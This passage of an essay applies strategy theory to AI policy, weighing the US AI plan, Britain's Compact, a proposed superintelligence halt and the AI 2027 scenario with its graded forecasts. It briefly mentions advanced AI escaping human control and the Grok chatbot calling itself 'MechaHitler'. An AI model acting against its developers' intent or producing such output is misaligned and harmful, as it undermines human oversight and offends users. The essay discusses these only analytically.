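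The plan is much vaguer about the race. It doesn't explain how to measure dominance, how large a lead America needs or how long that lead would last. It includes steps against chip smuggling but says little about whether export controls might push China to develop its own chips faster, the kind of omission Milevski criticised in military planning. The ninety-odd actions are grouped under three broad headings with no clear order of importance, which leaves them open to Rumelt's complaint about "dog's dinner" objectives. The largest gap is in how the plan deals with control of AI systems. It acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood and recommends research on the problem, but treats it mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Winning the race would not secure the benefits if the winner could lose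 control of its own systems.

Burnham puts that danger at the centre of his diagnosis, drawing on advice from the government's AI Security Institute. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), set out the risks in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. They warned that developers have "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what they want (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Yet one of the Compact's guardrails is that "AI does what we want". This is a blue-sky objective, because the government's own advisers think nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Another guardrail, that the public can be confident AI is "a force for good", is close to fluff. Disclosing risks, reporting incidents quickly and letting independent experts check developers are more useful, because people could start doing them now.

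The proposal does not specify a check result that would oblige a developer to stop, or a body with the power to enforce this. Its timing does not fit the diagnosis either. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (Reuters, 2026) reports Burnham's view that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow. But according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, which postpones the step it could take alone.

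Some measures Burnham announced with the Compact, such as a rapid review of every government department's cyber defences, respond to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. They may be sensible, but they would do little about AI that improves itself. His offer to let the institute evaluate companies' models fits the diagnosis better.

Scher and colleagues have the most complete kernel. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s. An inspector could check compliance with limits like these. They also state some of the conditions their plan depends on. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in late 2025, but warned that better AI or new ways of developing it could weaken the limits.

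They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. By Rumelt's standard this is a serious fault, because persuading the United States and China to inspect each other's chips may be as hard as the problem the agreement is meant to solve. Mathis (2026), in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, found that observers doubted the two governments could muster the will to rein in AI. The draft describes in detail how a halt would work once the two governments agreed to it, but has no comparable mechanism for getting them to agree.

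The halt would also be hard to judge afterwards. If it held and nobody built a superintelligence, supporters would credit the agreement. Sceptics could reply that nobody had been close to building one, or that a superintelligence would have been harmless. A successful halt would prevent the event that would most directly test the plan's diagnosis, so the evidence would have to come from how weaker systems behave.

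### Complete kernels and false diagnoses

On form alone, the halt does best and the Compact worst. That ranking doesn't show which plan would work, because a strategy can have a complete kernel and a false diagnosis. If gamers in the 1990s had cared mainly about price, Nvidia's diagnosis, policy and actions would still have fitted together, but the company would have spent its money on chips that too few people wanted. Likewise, if superintelligence is much further off than Scher and colleagues fear, or much easier to control, their careful limits would delay useful technology for little gain.

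The three AI diagnoses could all be true. America could be in a race with China to build something that neither can control. But each plan treats a different obstacle as the critical one, and the kernel includes no way to decide between them. Rumelt does want leaders to explain the difficulty. In a line from his book that Patrick copied into published reading notes, he asks for "a theory of why things haven't worked in the past", which is close to Meiser's theory of the challenge. But a leader can have such a theory without having checked it.

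It is also unclear whether strategies with good kernels succeed more often. Rumelt's evidence is mostly cases whose outcomes he already knew, and some have other possible explanations. He credits the improvement in Iraq after 2007 to General Petraeus's decision to protect civilians, who would then feel safe enough to give information about insurgents. Petraeus also arrived with five more brigades. Rumelt thinks the new strategy mattered more than the extra soldiers, but both changed at once, so the improvement alone cannot show that he is right.

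Rumelt makes a more testable prediction about Detroit's public schools, where nearly 90 per cent of elementary and middle school pupils fall short of proficiency in English. The district's plan, *Blueprint 2027*, does not diagnose why, and Rumelt predicts that this "dooms it to more of the same". A marked improvement in Detroit's scores under the plan would be evidence against his prediction.

### Vagueness that holds a coalition together

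The computer company DEC shows how a group of capable people can end up with fluff. In 1992 its senior executives disagreed about whether to keep building complete computer systems ("Boxes"), solve customers' problems ("Solutions") or design semiconductors ("Chips"). The chief executive, Ken Olsen, asked them to reach a consensus. A majority preferred Solutions to Boxes, another preferred Boxes to Chips, and another preferred Chips to Solutions, so whichever they chose, most of the group would have preferred something else (Condorcet's paradox). The executives settled on a commitment to "high-quality products and services" and to being a leader in data processing. Rumelt calls the statement "a political outcome".

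Rumelt means that as a criticism, and the economist John Kay shares his impatience, writing that seeking "buy-in" to a bad strategy "saves thought and minimises disagreement". A company can usually be this strict because its chief executive can choose one option and overrule the losers. Olsen's successor chose Chips within months, although Rumelt thinks the choice came five years too late to save DEC.

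Burnham cannot overrule the other members of the G20. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he has presented Britain as an honest broker, and a broker who publishes strict terms at the start may find that nobody will negotiate. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a plan that has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. For that purpose, a guardrail that every government can accept may be more useful than a precise one that several would reject. A public document may also omit parts of a strategy that officials have worked out in private.

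But this defence also depends on a causal claim, that governments that first agree on loose principles will later accept binding details they would have refused at first. They might instead sign the principles, take the credit and stop there. Burnham has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The early vagueness will have been a step towards agreement if later drafts of the Compact specify which test results require a developer to stop and who can enforce that. But if governments sign the four guardrails in 2027 much as they stand, they will have agreed on a vague statement to avoid a hard choice, as DEC's executives did.

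## Freedman's account of strategy as a story, and scenarios about AI

Posen and Rumelt both want a strategist to explain in advance how the planned actions will lead to the result. Lawrence Freedman, who taught war studies at King's College London, doubts that anyone can see that far ahead. In his book *Strategy* (2013), he traces the subject's history from chimpanzees, which form coalitions and deceive one another, to generals, revolutionaries and managers. He describes a strategy as a story about power, told in the future tense from the point of view of its leading character.

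Freedman also defines strategy as "the art of creating power", meaning getting more out of a situation than the starting balance of power would suggest. In *The Lion versus the Fox*, a review of the book, Hurst notes that this definition helps people assess outcomes but gives them little guidance on how to improve them. Even assessing an outcome requires a counterfactual estimate of what the starting balance would have produced.

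### Plots and scripts

Unlike a novelist, a strategist can't arrange every event to reach a chosen ending, because rivals and allies have other endings in mind. Freedman therefore prefers to think of strategies as *scripts*, a term from psychology for a person's expectations of how a familiar kind of situation will unfold. In Hurst's summary, the main advantage of a script is that it leaves room to improvise. Someone who goes to a restaurant expects to sit down, order, eat and pay, but can adjust if the kitchen has run out of fish.

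Freedman objects to step-by-step plans because they suggest "a predictable world, with cause and effect known in advance". He thinks a planner can anticipate only the leading character's first move with much certainty. Kearney's review of *Strategy* describes a related chapter on the myth of the "master strategist", who could supposedly foresee how the effects of one blow would spread through a whole society. Freedman argues that no mind could follow all the links, and that the people under attack would adapt.

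For Freedman, strategy starts "from an existing situation rather than a distant goal". The strategist makes a move, sees where it has led and works out the next one. The goal may change along the way, and the story seldom ends as the strategist first imagined.

The first idea for a move often comes from intuition. Freedman uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and associative, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. On his account, people use System 1 to read the situation and come up with a course of action, then use System 2 to look for arguments for and against it. This complicates testing, because a leader who chose a policy on instinct and found the reasons later may not change course when evidence contradicts those reasons.

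Scripts are easier to test than long plans in one way, because a strategist can predict how others will respond to the next move and soon see whether the prediction was right. But if the strategist may revise the goal as well as the means, no outcome has to count as a failure. Someone who works as Freedman describes can still learn from experience, provided they write down what they expect from each move before making it.

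### What stories leave out

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought stories were also misleading about causes. Taylor (2023), in *Strategy and the "standard story"*, quotes Tilly's mock recipe for what he called a *standard story*. The writer takes a few characters, gives them motives and resources, and makes everything important follow from their decisions. Preferably, the writer starts from an interesting outcome and works backward. Taylor, who teaches arts management, thinks the recipe describes most strategic planning fairly well.

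Tilly objected that most significant social processes have at least some crucial causes that do not fit this pattern. Some causes are indirect, build up slowly or arise from what many people do together. Others are unintended side effects or work through the physical environment. Stories easily leave these causes out. In the story of Howard Schultz and Starbucks, the customers changed the business at least as much as his insight in Milan did, but they are hard to cast as characters.

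A standard story can therefore describe every event accurately and still explain them wrongly. A strategist who relies on such a story may make a plan that acts only on the causes it includes.

### Why detail persuades

Stories are nevertheless a natural way to state a causal hypothesis. They put events in order and give people motives, which often supply the mechanism. A story with six events claims that each event will lead to the next, and each of these links is testable. However, adding a plausible detail often makes a story more convincing, even though it can never make the story more probable.

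The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper. They had questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The combination cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, since it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the combination and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

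Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving it a cause. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them could notice the inconsistency. Readers of a scenario are in much the same position, because they see the ending together with all its causes and rarely estimate how likely it is on its own.

A long story can be improbable even when each of its steps is likely. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so the scenario will probably not come true.

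That 26 per cent applies only to one route, and other routes may lead to the same ending. If the chain broke somewhere but events still had a 30 per cent chance of getting there another way, the probability of the ending would be 0.26 + (0.74 × 0.30), or about 48 per cent. A critic who multiplies the steps together has shown only that the story is unlikely as told, not that its ending is unlikely.

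### *AI 2027* as a chain of causes

A *scenario* is a dated, step-by-step story of how the future could unfold. The best-known one about AI appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. The main steps are:

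- **Late 2025:** OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with about a thousand times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.
- **Early 2026:** With help from its model Agent-1, the company improves its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI.
- **Mid-2026:** China's leaders, worried about falling behind, begin merging the country's AI research into a single collective.
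- **January and February 2027:** Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and Chinese spies steal it.
- **March 2027:** Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help produce Agent-3, which codes better than any human. The pace rises to four times normal.
- **End of 2027:** AI surpasses all humans at all tasks.

The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Its authors say they are not recommending anything, so the scenario is not itself a strategy. OpenBrain has one, though, and most of the plot depends on whether it works:

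*If a company uses its AI to speed up AI research (X), then it will have superhuman AI within about two years (Y), because each model helps to build a better one (M), provided that shortages of computing power and good judgement do not hold the research back (C).*

The scenario has much of Tilly's recipe, including a small cast with clear motives. But its authors wrote it one period at a time instead of working backward from an ending. They then threw the draft away and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people acted out the events.

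They also warned that the two halves of the story rest on different evidence. Through 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027 they relied on AI speeding up its own development, which they called "inherently much less predictable". They thought the final year of progress could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

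The date in the title is also looser than it looks. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, complains that the scenario is a short story presented as a rigorous forecast, although none of its authors thought 2027 was the median year. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count against the story but could not refute its authors' wider beliefs about AI.

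### How the authors graded it

Many of the claims about 2025 were precise enough to check. Two of the authors, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, checked them the following February in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table gives four of the results.

| Claim | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
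| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantitative measures were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but some of these had been easy. For example, one was that companies write documents describing how their models should behave, which they were already doing when the scenario came out.

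Another qualitative claim was hard to mark as right or wrong. In the scenario, AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. A footnote limited this claim to incidents that users did not provoke. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", in an episode that involved both user prompting and spontaneous behaviour. Lifland and Kokotajlo called it a potential counterexample but did not decide whether it was one.

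The 65 per cent figure also depended on choices about how to count. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, so the graders averaged within categories before averaging across them. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75 per cent. Progress on one measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with the authors' original model, but only 0.66 times when compared with their published graph, which contained an error. They disclosed all this, and their reason for averaging by category is sensible. But someone who preferred a different figure could have chosen another defensible method that produced it.

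A deeper problem with grading by pace is that slow progress can always delay the story without refuting it, unless there is a limit on how far events may depart from it. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the result to move the dates of the later events. At 65 per cent of the expected speed, the leap to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The adjustment is reasonable if the chain of causes is right and only the speed is wrong. Their method also checks whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they did not specify how large a departure would count.

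The grades also provided little evidence about the most important step, AI speeding up research. Trends in revenue and computing power could have continued without much of a speedup. The evidence suggested that the speedup was behind what the scenario predicted, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the start of 2025. They cited a controlled trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI roughly doubled their coding productivity.

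### The November 2026 update

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later and then earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, his median date for AI that could do virtually everything humans can was 2028, and by November 2025 it was 2030. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading that progress now looked more like 75 per cent of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

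Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months *ahead* of the scenario. They now expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

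This is better evidence for the scenario than anything in the February grading, because it concerns the mechanism. It is also a failure of the authors' own forecasting model. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4 per cent. For one of their new forecasts, they kept the model but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February 2027 date deserves less weight because it rests on a small, unusual subset of simulations from a model that had just made a poor forecast.

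Other writers differ in how cautiously they read the same evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent. He points out that when progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can change the date a lot.

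### An account in which institutions set the pace

The main rival to *AI 2027*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), has far less plot. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in it that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, however large its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they maintain that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes.

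Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They start their analysis by finding that bottleneck, then ask whether testing could be made faster. Their account consists largely of the causes that Tilly thought stories omit, such as professional habits and the gradual decisions of many organisations. This may make it less gripping than a story about stolen AI models, but that isn't evidence against it.

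The two accounts are hard to tell apart in the short run. Researchers from both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agreed that AI would probably soon match experts on most existing tests, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. High test scores and unreliable assistants would therefore not favour either account.

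Slow adoption also does little to show which account is right. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, describes superintelligence emerging inside a data centre in an "otherwise unchanged" world. Hospitals and law firms could change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect until the very end of that story.

More useful evidence would come from AI research itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If reviewers began accepting such papers regularly, the gap would be narrowing, as *AI 2027* requires. If they were still rejecting them in 2028, after AI had mastered the standard tests, the step in the scenario that depends on research judgement would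 probably have failed.

The accounts also differ on the rate of acceleration. METR's estimate should keep rising if each model helps to build a better one, but level off if automating one part of research only shifts the delay to another. The results so far fit both accounts, because AI could nearly double the speed of research by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to study.

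Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted in the joint essay that their normal-technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy AI with virtually all human abilities within a decade. This condition is clear, but by the time it was met, a government that had relied on their view would have little time to change course.

### Scenarios as ways to expose assumptions

Many people who write scenarios do not mean them as predictions. Climate researchers and planners at the oil company Shell write several, based on different assumptions, so that a decision-maker can check whether a policy works in all of them. CFG, a European think tank, used a similar approach for its AI scenarios, and began by listing 25 factors that could shape how the technology develops. The conjunction problem matters much less for scenarios used this way, because nobody needs any one of them to come true.

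Kokotajlo makes a version of this defence in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He concedes that a complete story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims, but recommends scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Writing a scenario can reveal a plot hole in a future that had seemed plausible. It can also show that a future he had dismissed as crazy is made of steps that each make "perfect sense".

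The second benefit is suspect, because the forecasters in Istanbul could have given the same reason for their mistake. A person who discovers a new route to an outcome may be right to consider the outcome more likely than before. But they should still give the detailed story a lower probability than the outcome, and they can't judge how much to raise either probability from the feeling that every step makes sense.

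Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, shows that parts of a story can prove right even when the whole does not. Writing in August 2021, he anticipated American restrictions on chip sales to China, training runs costing $100 million, and AI that writes notes to itself before answering. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate technologies for liberals and conservatives, which did not happen. He told Collier that one reason may have been a political shift among technology companies, a kind of collective change that is hard to foresee when writing a story about machines. People remember the essay partly because so much of it came true, so it is weak evidence about how scenarios usually perform.

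*AI 2027* cannot rely entirely on this defence, since its authors said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also hope that governments and companies will act on the danger they describe, and the November update calls for an industry-wide pause. If companies did pause, the forecast for 2027 would go untested, just as the proposed halt to superintelligence would leave the diagnosis behind it untested.

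## The argument that strategists cannot control outcomes

Freedman thinks a planner can anticipate little beyond the first move. Some sceptics go further and doubt that plans much affect results. If they are right, any claim of the form "if X, then Y" is a poor guide to war and foreign policy.

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Richard Betts (2000), a political scientist at Columbia University, collected the arguments that strategists cannot control outcomes. He defines strategy as "a plan for using military means to achieve political ends". In his view, a government has no good reason to start a war if it can't explain how killing people will bring about its political goal.

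Betts sets out and answers ten critiques of the idea that strategy can work in practice. The critiques concern foresight and hindsight, psychology, organisations, and politics. He argues from examples and does not count how often strategies succeed, so his article can show that an obstacle is real, but not how often it decides a war.

### Churchill in 1940 and MacArthur in 1950

The first critique is that people can justify almost any strategy when they choose it, and nobody can yet prove them wrong. Once everyone knows the result, historians credit the winners with foresight they may not have had.

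In late May 1940, as France was collapsing, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to explore possible peace terms. Winston Churchill refused. The government hoped that bombing, blockade and revolts in occupied Europe would wear Germany down, but it badly overestimated what these could do. Britain ended up on the winning side largely because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States that December, decisions Britain did not control. In the four-part form used earlier, Y came true although M was mostly wrong. If Hitler had chosen differently, Churchill might now be remembered as a romantic who refused to face facts.

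General Douglas MacArthur was right about the Inchon landing in the Korean War and, within a few months, wrong about Chinese intervention. The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* recounts how North Korea captured Seoul on 28 June 1950 and kept advancing south. MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, proposed a landing behind North Korean lines at Inchon, a port with enormous tides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had serious doubts, and MacArthur himself called it a 5,000-to-1 gamble. The landing succeeded in September. He then pushed north towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, believing that the Chinese would not intervene in strength. They did, and drove his forces back south of Seoul.

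Inchon is now famous as a masterstroke and the advance to the Yalu as a blunder. A sceptic would ask what anyone could have known beforehand that distinguished the two. In this case, China had warned through the Indian ambassador in early October that it would fight if American troops crossed into North Korea, and Chinese soldiers had already attacked before MacArthur launched his final offensive in November. But officials in Washington took the warning for a bluff, which it could have been.

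Betts also asks whether a strategist who wins with a 30 per cent chance of success is better than one who loses with a 40 per cent chance. The winner will probably be promoted, although the loser chose the plan more likely to work.

One result does little to correct that mistake. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a strategy had a 30 per cent or a 40 per cent chance of success. A success should raise the observer's probability for the higher figure from 50 to only 57 per cent, and a failure should lower it to 46 per cent. The observer would need more than a hundred comparable attempts to tell the two apart with much confidence, and no government fights that many comparable wars.

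Betts answers that a strategist can still judge a risk in advance by comparing the odds with the stakes. Churchill told his colleagues that nations which went down fighting rose again, while those which surrendered tamely were finished. Someone who believed that and expected any peace with Hitler to be a trap could reasonably fight on at poor odds. The advance to the Yalu would have been reasonable only at much better odds, because South Korea had already been recovered and the advance risked war with China.

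This reply makes it possible to criticise a strategy before the result is known, but two people who value the stakes differently can still reach opposite verdicts. Testing the mechanism separately from the outcome also helps. The Butt Report of August 1941 examined photographs taken by British bombers and found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. That was strong evidence against one part of Churchill's reasoning, long before anyone knew who would win the war.

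### Chance, chaos and indirect effects

The second critique is that results rarely follow plans, even when the plans were sensible. War involves so many interacting causes that a strategist can't control enough of them to produce the effect he wants.

One version of the argument compares strategists with investors. According to the random-walk theory of the stock market, share prices already reflect what investors know, so nobody can reliably predict the next movement, and an investor with a long winning streak has probably been lucky. Victorious generals may have been lucky too. If 32 generals each fight five battles at even odds, on average one of them will win all five by chance, and biographers will attribute his record to genius.

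The comparison is a useful warning about praising winners, but it fails as a general theory of war. Share prices are hard to predict because thousands of investors compete to use the same information until little advantage is left. No similar process evens the odds between two armies when one has more troops and can read the other's codes. The theory is also about beating other investors, and someone who can't do that can still buy a cheap fund that tracks the whole market and reasonably expect a profit over several decades.

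Other sceptics appeal to chaos theory, the study of systems, such as the weather, in which a tiny difference at the start can produce a huge difference later. These systems follow fixed laws, but nobody can measure their starting state precisely enough to forecast them far ahead. If war is like this, a lost message or a sudden fog could change the result of a campaign.

Betts accepts that war often behaves this way but denies that it always does. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next January, but they know that January in Chicago will be colder than July. Likewise, a planner may be unable to predict how a battle will unfold but still be right that an army without fuel will stop moving.

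He also replies, more generally, that acting on any knowledge involves prediction. A commander who sends for ammunition expects it to be useful when it arrives. A sceptic who advises a government to stay out of a war because wars are unpredictable is predicting that staying out will turn out better. If chaos made all such judgements worthless, the sceptic's advice would be worthless too.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist at Columbia, made a subtler case in his book *System Effects* (1997). He argued that in a system, a change in one relationship alters others, so people can't work out the total effect by adding up the direct effects. Actors respond to each other, and their responses can defeat the purpose of the original action.

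Germany's policy before and during the First World War is a good illustration. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Grand Strategy* (Brands, 2012), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes it. Germany built a battle fleet to become a leading sea power, but this made an enemy of Britain, whose naval spending it could not match. To cope with fighting France and Russia at once, Germany planned to send troops through neutral Belgium, and doing so brought a wavering Britain into the war. In 1917 it resumed unrestricted submarine warfare to starve Britain into submission, and the United States joined its enemies. Each step made some sense as a response to the problem in front of the planners.

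Brands, however, thinks the example shows how much harm bad strategy can do, not that good strategy is impossible. In his view, the submarine campaign was almost certain to bring the Americans into the war, so a careful strategist could have foreseen that indirect effect. But Brands is judging with hindsight, so Betts's first critique applies to him as well. Jervis did not conclude that people should give up either, because he thought that those who understood a system could sometimes anticipate its reactions, or use them to get what they wanted indirectly.

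### Minds, organisations and democracies

The remaining critiques concern the people who make strategy and the institutions that carry it out. One is that leaders don't know their own motives. A president may go to war out of a fear of looking weak while believing that the national interest requires it, in which case the strategy's political goal was never the real one. Evidence for or against this claim is very hard to find. Even if it is true, the war may still serve its official purpose, and other people can judge whether it does without knowing the president's motives.

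People also have trouble keeping many variables in mind at once, and they tend to interpret new information to fit what they already believe. These limits are better established than the claim about hidden motives. They count mainly against elaborate calculation, since experienced people often decide well enough using rules of thumb.

Cultural differences also make *coercion*, the use of force to change an enemy's mind, harder. American leaders gradually stepped up the bombing of North Vietnam after 1965 to signal that worse would follow unless Hanoi gave way. An enemy with different assumptions may see such restraint as a lack of resolve. This problem affects only strategies that depend on the enemy understanding a message, not those that destroy its ability to fight.

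The most familiar organisational critique is based on *friction*, Clausewitz's term for the many small mishaps that make everything in war harder than it looks on paper. A strategy that depends on precise timing may fail because a unit is late or an order is unclear. But friction affects both sides, so a commander only needs to cope with it better than the enemy does, and can choose a plan with room for error.

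Large organisations also suffer from *goal displacement*, in which their routines become ends in themselves. American commanders in Vietnam came to treat the number of enemy dead as a measure of success, whether or not those deaths brought a political settlement closer. But an army needs routines to supply and move hundreds of thousands of people, so the practical question is whether political leaders know enough about military operations to notice when a routine no longer serves its purpose.

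War may also change the goal it was meant to serve. The United Nations forces entered Korea to save the South, but after Inchon their commanders set out to unify the peninsula. A government may be acting rationally when it revises its aims in response to changing losses and opportunities, but it makes a mistake if it adopts a larger aim without checking whether the old means can achieve it.

The political critiques apply especially to democracies. Voters replace leaders before long-term strategies can work, and rival factions have to compromise. Clausewitz remarked that nobody who wanted to cross a wide ditch would start by jumping halfway. *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (Walling, 2015), a review of a later book by Betts, explains how Betts applied this to President Clinton's interventions in Somalia and the Balkans. Clinton put American troops in danger without sending enough of them to achieve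 anything decisive.

But elections can interrupt bad strategies as well as good ones. Brands cites Walter Russell Mead, another writer on American foreign policy, who argues that democracy helps grand strategy in the long run because it gives a country ways to correct its mistakes. Containment survived eight changes of president, although Brands also notes the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that it was a series of different strategies with one purpose. Compromises don't always fall short either, since a limited deployment may be the right size for a limited aim.

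Some of the ten critiques are hard to reconcile. Blaming friction, bureaucrats or compromise for spoiling a strategy implies that it could have worked if people had carried it out properly. But according to the second critique, even a well-executed plan gives strategists little control over the result. A sceptic can believe that some wars fail for one reason and some for the other, but then strategy is impossible only in certain circumstances, and somebody has to work out which ones.

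### Simple plans and fewer wars

Betts's conclusion lies between the two sides. He thinks any particular strategy has weak prospects of being carried out successfully, at best, but he describes conditions in which strategy can work. Walling, who taught at the US Naval War College, summarises the resulting advice as follows. Governments should avoid wars unless the stakes are extraordinarily high and there is good evidence of a reasonable chance of success. If they fight, they should concentrate their forces and try to win quickly with a simple plan.

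The preference for few parts follows from the same arithmetic that makes a long scenario improbable, since each extra step is another chance for the plan to fail. Simple plans are also easier to test, because when one fails, investigators have fewer places to look for the fault and its defenders have fewer auxiliary assumptions to blame.

But a plan's chance of success depends on how many of its steps *must* succeed. A general who prepares two independent routes to the same objective, each with an even chance of working, has a more complicated plan but a 75 per cent chance that at least one route will work. This kind of complexity protects against failure, as long as the two efforts don't compete for the same trucks and fuel.

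Walling thinks Betts has almost reinvented the Powell Doctrine, the view associated with General Colin Powell that the United States should be slow to go to war and then use overwhelming force. He objects that this leaves too few options between overwhelming force and inaction. Some threats need a response but do not justify a full-scale war, and a government may prefer to meet them with drone strikes or special operations, despite the danger of half-measures.

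Uncertainty does not automatically favour restraint, either. Churchill could not have escaped it by negotiating in 1940, because he would have been gambling on Hitler's future conduct. To argue for restraint, Betts also has to claim that the losses from starting a war are usually more certain than the gains. That is plausible, especially for *preventive* wars, which a state starts to head off a danger that may never arrive. But it is itself a generalisation about cause and effect, and a careful sceptic would want to check it against the historical record.

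### From strategy to grand strategy

Edelstein and Krebs (2015) extended the argument from war to foreign policy as a whole in *Delusions of grand strategy*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* in November 2015. Since 1986, American law has required the president to send Congress a regular statement of national security strategy, and they argued that the country would be better off without this ritual. Strategising makes sense, they wrote, if a state has consistent preferences, can compare the costs and benefits of its options, and can carry out what it decides. They thought none of this was possible, and cited Betts as having shown that strategy is an illusion. This makes Betts sound more sceptical than he was, because he had also answered the critiques he stated.

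Edelstein and Krebs's more original claim is that strategising does harm. Officials who take part in a review want to justify their budgets, and missing a threat damages them more politically than imagining one. So they list too many threats. The government then adopts aggressive policies, other states feel threatened and respond, and the danger becomes real. Edelstein and Krebs cite President Clinton's 1994 strategy, which warned of more diverse dangers when the United States was exceptionally safe, and President Obama's "pivot" to Asia. Obama meant the pivot to make the region more secure, but many in China saw it as the start of containment.

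Neither example isolates the effect of strategising. The 1994 document shows that officials saw threats everywhere, but they might have done so without writing it. China was reacting to a change in American policy, which a president could have made without a formal review. It is also less clear how producing the documents could cause so much trouble if, as Edelstein and Krebs suggest, they are mostly ceremony with little influence on policy.

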